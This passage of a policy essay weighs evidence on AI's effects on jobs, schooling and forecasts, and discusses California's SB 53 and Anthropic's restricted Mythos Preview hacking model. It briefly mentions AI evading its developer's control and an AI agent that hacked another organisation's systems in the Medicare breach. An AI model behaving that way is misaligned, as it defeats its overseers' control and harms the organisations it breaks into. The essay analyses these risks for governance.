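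Other studies disagree about which workers AI harms and whether it affects their wages or their employment. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations by how much people actually use the AI model Claude for them. They found slower real wage growth in high-use occupations but no detectable effect on employment, whereas Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the reverse. The studies looked at different age groups, which explains some of the difference. But Edlich and Slok found the largest wage effect among service workers and none among top earners, which is odd if AI is the cause, since AI can help with so much of what highly paid office workers do. Low earners' pay had risen unusually fast just after the pandemic, and a return to normal could look like an effect of AI.

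Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports Goldman's findings that displaced workers need about five weeks longer to find work and that those aged 35 and over are hit hardest. This is compatible with the payroll study, because companies can stop hiring young people and dismiss few older workers, while those few still fare worse after losing their jobs.

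Students may be choosing subjects based on what they expect AI to do rather than what it has already done. Fortune (2026) reports that Goldman found students moving away from AI-exposed subjects, perhaps faster than in earlier adjustments. Those took a few years because students waited to see how graduates fared. The Economic Innovation Group, however, did not find students avoiding such degrees. If Goldman is right, publicity about a capability can change people's lives before anyone adopts it, and neither side of the debate about pace says much about this.

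### Three trials of AI tutors

Schools are useful for separating capability from use, because researchers can give similar students the same AI tutor or none. Three randomised trials reported conflicting results in 2026.

| Trial | How students used the tutor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone, Google's Gemini tutor | Teachers led its use for eight weeks | Maths scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations |
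| 18 middle schools in Tennessee, Khan Academy with an AI tutor | Students could open it but seldom did | Small gains, similar to Khan Academy without the tutor |
| A US university, 30 instructors | Students had access as part of a course | Final grades fell by 0.37 standard deviations |

A gain of 0.26 standard deviations would move a student from the middle of the class to above about 60 percent of it. Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (2026) reports that this is more than a year of typical progress there, although stronger students gained most. A fall of 0.37 standard deviations would move a student from the middle down to about the 36th percentile. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) bases the university result on a comparison of sections of the same course.

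In Tennessee, the obstacle was plainly low use. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) did not find much benefit from a tutor that students rarely opened, and a better model would not have helped them until they used it more. The university trial is more worrying, because access alone made things worse. Students may have let the tutor do the thinking and then had to sit the exam without it.

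These results favour the diffusion and institutional accounts, which both predict that the same technology will have different effects depending on how an organisation uses it. The acceleration account barely addresses classrooms. Still, the trials differ in country, student age, subject, product and measure of success, so they don't prove that teachers caused the difference in results. Students in Sierra Leone may also have had fewer alternatives to the tutor, which would leave more room for improvement.

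### The record of forecasts

Todd, a writer on AI and careers, compared predictions from the previous 18 months with what had happened by October 2026. The table adds figures from Lifland and Kokotajlo's grading of their own scenario, *AI 2027*. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems. The time horizon is the length of software task that AI completes 80 percent of the time, measured by how long the task takes a person.

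| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |
| SWE-bench Verified, a programming test | 85% by mid-2025 (*AI 2027*) | 74.5% |
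| Work tasks done with AI help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Revenue of the largest AI company | $38 billion in September 2026 (*AI 2027*) | About $65 billion |
| Growth and employment | No large effect yet (most forecasters) | No large effect yet |

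Most people badly underestimated how fast AI capabilities would improve. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting political events, and the general public did worst. AI researchers did better but still expected progress to be too slow, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Forecasts of adoption were more accurate. Todd's median forecast for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, which he thinks may prove too high, although his forecasts of test scores were much too low.

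Lifland and Kokotajlo scored their scenario, *AI 2027*, against actual progress. In February 2026 they estimated that progress was moving at about 65 percent of the scenario's speed, and by July, with more data, at about 75 percent. At 75 percent, events that the scenario places a year apart would happen sixteen months apart. The result depends somewhat on the method, since averaging across individual predictions instead of categories had already given 75 percent in February.

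Their forecasts of automated research have moved a good deal since. In April, Kokotajlo brought forward his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, then used METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. If METR is right, the speed-up from AI is five months ahead of the scenario. All the forecasters now think an AI better than the best human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. The forecasters are well informed, but their forecasts can shift by a year or more in a few months, so they deserve wide margins of error.

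Forecasters have predicted AI's effects on society better than its capabilities. Most correctly expected no large effect on growth or jobs by now, but some may have been right for the wrong reason. If a superforecaster expected little economic change because they expected weak AI, the outcome does little to support their reasoning, since AI did not turn out to be weak. Todd expected fast progress and still wrote that most of the economy would carry on much as usual. The lack of large economic effects is better evidence for his view, and for Kapoor and Narayanan's, because it continued even though capability exceeded nearly everyone's expectations.

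The deadlines for the bolder predictions about jobs have not yet passed. In May 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei said AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. Unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*, but Amodei's period runs until May 2030. In *AI 2027*, companies almost stop hiring new programmers only in July 2027. It is also too early to judge Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction that the world in 2027 will look much like it did in 2025.

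Economic evidence so far fits the claim that adoption sets the pace better than the claim that capability does. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the best AI agents first passed a 40 percent success rate on freelance projects only in November 2026. That is too recent to distinguish a three-year delay in adoption from a thirty-year one.

### Measurements that would separate the accounts

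The most useful thing to measure is the delay between AI becoming able to do a kind of work and people using it for that work. For each kind of freelance work, researchers could record when AI first succeeds on half of the projects and when clients start giving it half of the work. If the delay is three years both for abilities that appeared in 2024 and for those that appeared in 2026, adoption sets the pace. If it shrinks to a few months, electricity and computers are becoming less useful as precedents.

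The November models offer an early version of this test. The best score on freelance projects nearly doubled with one release, a change sudden enough that researchers could look for its effect in the next few rounds of the Census survey. The survey would need to ask workplaces how many hours of work involve AI and how much AI output nobody checks, to distinguish companies that rely on AI from those where someone occasionally uses a chatbot.

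Productivity figures would be more informative if statisticians separated industries that build AI from those that use it. Faster growth in insurance or accounting would suggest adoption, while faster growth in chip manufacturing would mostly reflect chip sales. Researchers with payroll data could also compare hiring before and after a company gives its staff a new model, although early adopters tend to differ from other companies in other ways.

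An experiment could avoid that last problem. A company with many branches could divide them at random into four groups. One would keep the old model and procedures, another would get a new model, a third would keep the old model but get help to reorganise its work, and the fourth would get both. Schools could do the same with AI tutors and teacher training. Suppose a new tutor alone raised scores by 0.05 standard deviations and teacher training alone raised them by 0.25. For those students and models, improving how the tutor is used would then have five times the effect of improving its capability.

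The experiment would also test whether AI can itself make the changes that organizations need in order to use it. If branches that got only the new model soon worked as well as those that got only the help, the delays that Kapoor and Narayanan describe would shrink with every release.

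## What governance gains from a theory and what it costs

Experiments like these would take years, and legislators often have to decide sooner. A theory of social change can help them choose what to watch, where to step in and when. California made all of these choices in *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), or SB 53, its law on the most advanced AI models. The law covers models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. If a developer of such a model has more than $500 million in yearly revenue, it must publish how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks and follow what it publishes.

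### Choosing what to watch

SB 53 narrows officials' attention by defining a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a biological or similar weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user.

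This definition makes sense if the worst harm from AI will come suddenly, from a few very capable models, but it leaves out harm that builds up gradually. If an AI system used in thousands of clinics caused 1,000 deaths in a year, one at a time, the total would be 20 times the law's threshold, but no single incident would come near it. Someone who accepts the institutional account would also want officials to watch slower changes, such as shifts in which groups can still get a decision reversed.

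SB 53 also missed some sudden events. Under the law, a developer has to report a loss of control if it causes death or injury. If an agent breaks into another organisation's computers and hurts nobody, as in the Medicare breach, the developer usually doesn't have to report it. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers this gap a mistake. Legislators could have required reports of much smaller incidents than the catastrophes they wanted to prevent.

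### Avoid, defend, remedy

Officials who have chosen a harm to prevent still need to decide where to interrupt the events that lead to it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a chain in which someone develops a capability, it becomes available, someone uses it dangerously, and the use causes an initial harm that leads to wider damage. Governments and companies can limit what a model can do or who can have it. The paper is mainly about how society can avoid dangerous use, defend against it or remedy its consequences once a capability is available.

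In the paper's main example, a criminal uses AI to write emails that trick an arms manufacturer's staff into giving him access to secret designs. The manufacturer can make the attack harder to attempt by hiding its employees' names and contact details (avoidance). It can train staff to recognise such emails and let very few of them open the most sensitive files (defence). If the criminal gets in anyway, false documents on the servers make the stolen designs less useful to a foreign buyer (remedy).

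None of these measures has to work perfectly. Suppose 1,000 emails a year lead to 50 break-ins that cost $100,000 each, or $5 million. If the company halves the number of emails, the share that succeed and the cost of each break-in, the yearly loss falls to one eighth, or $625,000. This assumes the criminal doesn't respond by sending more emails, which AI makes very cheap.

The same questions produce ideas for very different dangers, as some of the paper's other examples show.

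| Danger | Avoid | Defend | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorists use AI to attack a power grid | Cooperate across borders to prosecute attackers | Use AI to find and repair weaknesses | Give hospitals backup power and rehearse restarting the grid |
| AI-made fakes mislead voters | Make election interference a crime | Help people verify genuine recordings | Investigate openly and, in extreme cases, rerun the election |
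| Institutions leave important decisions to AI | Restrict automation until systems have proved trustworthy | Require human oversight and audits | Remove harmful AI systems from critical roles |

Bernardi and colleagues expect limits on models to become harder to enforce as training gets cheaper. The computing for GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computation than GPT-3. This trend is a good argument against relying on limits to control any fixed level of capability. The argument is weaker for the newest models, which only a few companies can afford to build. A government might still restrict those in the months before other models match them.

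The chain produces a list of options but no ranking. A government choosing between restricting a model and buying generators for hospitals needs to know how soon attackers will have the capability and how long the generators will take to install. Bernardi and colleagues therefore recommend a repeating cycle in which society assesses the risks, chooses responses, carries them out and measures whether they worked. They note that societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

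### When to write detailed rules

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains why Anthropic changed its mind about the timing of regulation. In 2023 and 2024, the company believed that AI might one day help people make biological weapons or might act dangerously on its own, but it didn't know what form these risks would take or how to test for them. A detailed law could have created a lot of useless work and missed the main dangers. Amodei says Anthropic had this problem with its own voluntary rules, where requirements that hardly matter can take up 95 percent of the effort while some of the biggest risks are left out.

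Anthropic therefore supported laws that would produce evidence. California's governor had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. SB 53 followed their report and is much narrower than SB 1047 and "very light-touch", according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 because it relied on disclosure instead of detailed technical requirements. New York and Illinois now have broadly similar laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

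The governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. Less than nine months later Amodei wrote that transparency was no longer enough, mainly because Claude Mythos Preview had shown that AI could threaten banks and critical infrastructure. He now wants the United States to treat the most advanced models somewhat like aircraft. Outside experts would test them for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could block a model that failed. He thinks stricter rules may become necessary but doesn't want to write them yet.

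In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) take nearly the opposite view, arguing that the case for strong intervention can weaken as evidence accumulates because the harm may have spread too far to stop. Similarly, closing borders against a new virus helps most early on, when little is known about it.

The comparison works for measures that don't depend on the details. A closed border slows any virus that travellers carry, and protecting a model from thieves is useful whatever the model turns out to be able to do. Governments could reasonably have required good security in 2024, but a law specifying which tests a model must pass would have needed knowledge nobody had. So Amodei's argument justifies delaying some rules but not all. Delay also has drawbacks, and he himself worries that the first serious government actions are at least a year behind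 the technology.

### Indicators and conditional commitments

Officials also need to notice when events depart from what they expected. Britain's AI Security Institute tracks how fast AI is getting better at hacking. In November 2025 it estimated that this ability was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. That raised the expected improvement over a year from nearly threefold to nearly sixfold. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend.

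This indicator suits the acceleration account because it measures what AI can do. Someone who believes the diffusion account would rather know how long hospitals and water companies take to install a security update. An economist might count the losses from attacks. If AI models' hacking ability rose sharply while losses stayed flat, either defenders would be keeping up or attackers would not yet be using the models, and one could not tell which from the institute's figure.

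An indicator is more useful when somebody commits to act on it. A conditional commitment states in advance what a company or government will do if something happens, so people who disagree about whether it will happen can still agree on the response. SB 53 makes some of these commitments legally binding. A large developer must publish the capability thresholds it uses, describe the safeguards it will apply based on its assessments, and comply with its own document. But the company chooses the thresholds and can change them later, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company whose model was about to reach a threshold could therefore raise it, although the public would soon find out.

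Governments could make such promises about jobs. Amodei suggests wage insurance, which would pay $15,000 to a worker who moved from a $60,000 job to a $45,000 one. He also suggests long-term income support if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, but doesn't say what evidence should start either programme. A legislature could decide that wage insurance begins when unemployment among office workers stays above 6 percent for six months. Nobody would have to prove that AI was responsible, and if the jobs never disappeared the programme would cost almost nothing. But the unemployment rate could miss some of the harm, because it may hardly rise if companies stop hiring young people who then return to university.

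### One capability, seven kinds of advice

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and warned that the model was unusually good at finding flaws in software and using them to break in. The company gave access only to selected organisations, which could use it to secure their software under Project Glasswing, a programme offering up to $100 million in credits. Each theory of social change would have implied somewhat different advice for Anthropic and governments.

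A lawyer who followed Bennett Moses would first have cautioned against exaggerating the problem, since breaking into computers was already a crime. The new difficulty was that customs for reporting flaws assume that people find them slowly. Software makers normally get some time to fix a flaw before anyone publishes it, and attackers with AI might find it during that time. The lawyer would have recommended shorter deadlines and clearer liability for companies that leave known flaws open, but the legal theory is less helpful for deciding whether to release the model.

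According to the diffusion account, defenders needed the tool quickly, and the slowest organisations needed people to install the repairs. A restriction would make sense only if it gave defenders a head start.

Supporters of the acceleration account would have treated the model mainly as a warning about its successors. They would have wanted Anthropic to guard it against theft, tell the government about it before the announcement, and limit its use inside the company too.

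The economic models direct attention to bottlenecks. For example, a team that can repair 120 serious flaws a month can keep up with 100 reports a month. If reports rise to 242 in April and 362 in May, 364 flaws are waiting at the end of May, and every additional discovery lengthens the queue. An economist would spend the next dollar on repairing flaws rather than on searching for more.

From an institutional point of view, the main problem was that a private company decided who could defend themselves first. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes the recipients as a few major technology companies. Public criteria for access, with places for small hospitals and town governments, would have spread the advantage more evenly. Events in the following months strengthened this concern. On 12 June the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to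 two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). A foreign company that relied on either model for its defences would have lost access to it.

A list of regulated applications would have been hard to use here, because defenders and attackers both begin by searching for the same flaws. Lawmakers could ban attacks and require banks and power companies to repair flaws promptly, but those rules would not have helped Anthropic decide whom to trust with the model. People who rely on incident response would probably have released it with close monitoring and waited to see whether attacks increased. That would have produced better evidence about the danger, but the attackers' first targets would have been harmed.

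### How the restriction looks in hindsight

Anthropic's decision came closest to the advice from the diffusion account, because it gave defenders a head start. Two months later, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and found good support for only part of the company's warning.

The improvement in exploiting flaws was real. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests and put the model roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, also describes a step up. If other developers had kept to the earlier trend, they would have caught up around November 2026, so the restriction could probably delay the spread of these abilities by months but not years. Even that may be an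 overestimate. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) reports that by late June the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand thought nobody could keep such abilities away from malicious users any longer.

The gain in finding flaws was less clear. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But spending on the search for flaws had also surged, and older models were already good at finding them. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked piece of software that other AI tools had already searched, and reported four that were not real. If much of the increase came from the extra spending, governments could have had some of the same benefit earlier by paying for searches with older models.

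Mythos Preview produced fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious, which saves time for the people who check the reports. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) found that early users still needed people to direct the models and verify the results. The evidence therefore supports the economic advice particularly well. Anthropic seems to agree, since its later proposals would have the government pay for capacity to handle 10 to 100 times as many reports, each in less than a week.

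*Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reported that by May, early fears of a wave of hacking looked overstated. The absence of such a wave could mean that the danger was exaggerated or that Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview worked. Sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 was about as capable and that its launch caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI explains that some of those comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, and that the version Anthropic restricted was much better at exploiting flaws. The launch of GPT-5.5 is therefore weak evidence that a general release of Mythos Preview would have been safe.

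### Misdirected effort and missing staff

A wrong theory can waste money for years, because laws and agencies outlast the beliefs that produced them. The framework that Anthropic (2026) published with Amodei's essay concentrates on the same four risks. Under the essay's proposal, the government could block models only because of those risks, which is a sensible way to keep officials from punishing a company for political reasons. But an agency that hires experts on weapons and hacking will be slow to notice a danger of another kind, and would have no power to stop it. Past forecasts give little reason to think that anyone can list every danger.

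Agencies may also lack the staff to apply a correct theory. SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries are useful only if somebody in the office can tell a careful assessment from a superficial one. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects California's choices in carrying out the law to affect AI governance well beyond the state.

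Under Anthropic's framework, independent evaluators would supply much of the expertise, but Anthropic acknowledges that a mature system of them doesn't exist yet. Developers who choose their own evaluators may pick the most lenient ones, so Anthropic suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in important cases. That would help, although rating them well also takes expertise.

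### Theories that suit their promoters

Companies have reasons to prefer some theories of social change over others. A developer that calls its product dangerously powerful is also advertising it. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing". Days after filing to go public, the company, worth $965 billion, suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicts that CEO Dario Amodei's proposals will bring new accusations that the company wants strict rules to lock in its dominance.

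Other companies gain from a theory that AI changes little or that governments can safely wait. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry weakened SB 53 and led to the loss of safety and liability provisions.

A theory can be true even if it makes its promoter rich, so the best response is to check the parts that outsiders can check, as Epoch AI's review did for Mythos Preview. It also helps to work out whom a proposal would hurt. Anthropic's framework would apply only to developers that train very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. That would exempt most start-ups, which weakens the charge that Anthropic wants to keep small rivals out. But a challenger that has just grown past the limit would have to build a compliance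 department, which Anthropic already has.

### What rival theorists agree on

In November 2025, the people behind two of the most opposed theories published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It grew out of a workshop where some of them spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

The two sides agreed by making their claims conditional. Both accept that AI will remain a normal technology until someone builds "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can, as well as the best of them but faster and cheaper. They also accept that the world would not be normal at all if strong AGI arrived within ten years, but they disagree about whether that is likely.

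This left room for several shared policies. Both sides want developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to examine models during and after training, and the law to protect whistleblowers. They want governments to hire people who understand AI. They oppose giving current AI systems control over nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions, and they think people should treat every system as possibly misaligned. They also want governments to watch for rapid progress that a company keeps secret, although Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that automated AI research would produce superintelligence.

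Agreement between rivals on a policy is useful evidence that the policy doesn't depend on either theory, but their shared predictions can still be wrong. Both sides expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science by itself in early 2029, but AI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in September 2026. This mistake doesn't weaken the case for disclosure and audits, because they are at least as useful when AI improves faster than expected.

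The statement doesn't address some of the hardest choices, such as whether companies should publish their most powerful models for anyone to download or whether governments should slow AI research. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, look for agreement on broader aims, including that people keep meaningful control over their lives alongside AI and that rival powers remain stable enough to arrange this. Most theorists could accept those aims and still disagree about any particular law.

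### Policies for several futures

A government can also look for a policy that does tolerably well whichever theory is right. The table gives invented losses, in billions of dollars, for three policies.

| Policy | AI changes society slowly | AI changes society quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing for now | 0 | 100 |
| Strict limits on new models | 40 | 20 |
| Reporting rules, better defences and power to act later | 10 | 45 |

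Although the mixed policy is never the best of the three once the outcome is known, it has the lowest expected loss for anyone who puts the chance of rapid change between about 15 and 55 percent. Someone who says 20 percent and someone who says 50 percent could therefore vote for the same law. A government that distrusts these percentages can instead compare the largest amount by which each policy could fall short of the best choice. That amount is 80 for doing nothing, 40 for strict limits and 25 for the mixed policy.

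The result depends on whether acting later would work. If the mixed policy lost 70 instead of 45 when change was rapid, it would be the best choice only for probabilities between 25 and about 38 percent. People who expect sudden, irreversible harm can therefore reasonably reject a compromise.

Better defences are the easiest part of such a policy to justify. Anthropic's framework recommends reserves of respirators, systems that detect unfamiliar diseases, and replacements for old computer equipment at power and water companies. It calls many of these measures worth taking "regardless of how AI develops". A respirator protects a nurse equally well from a natural epidemic and from one planned with the help of AI. The framework also points out that such defences take years to build, so governments can't wait for a crisis to show which theory is right.

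Rules can be more flexible than equipment. SB 53 lets a state department recommend changes to who is covered, and Anthropic proposes that an agency review the equivalent criteria at least once a year. Kolt and colleagues compared four prominent frameworks from the United States, China and the European Union and found that all allow for revision but none specifies what information should prompt it. They consider this only partly a defect, because rules that try to cover every contingency tend to fail. Schrepel's idea of a fixed threshold for starting a review would be a reasonable compromise. For example, three months of attacks at twice the usual rate could trigger a review without determining its outcome.

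Some staff at AI companies want to prepare for a much larger decision, whether to slow AI development. In a July statement reported by Fortune (2026), they asked Washington to support international work on tools that would let the world "pace" development later, particularly if AI systems start to design their successors faster than people can understand. They didn't ask for a slowdown now. Such tools would be worth having under most theories, and building them commits nobody to using them. But if governments don't agree beforehand on what observation should lead to a slowdown, whichever company or country is ahead at the time will have a strong reason to dispute that one is needed.
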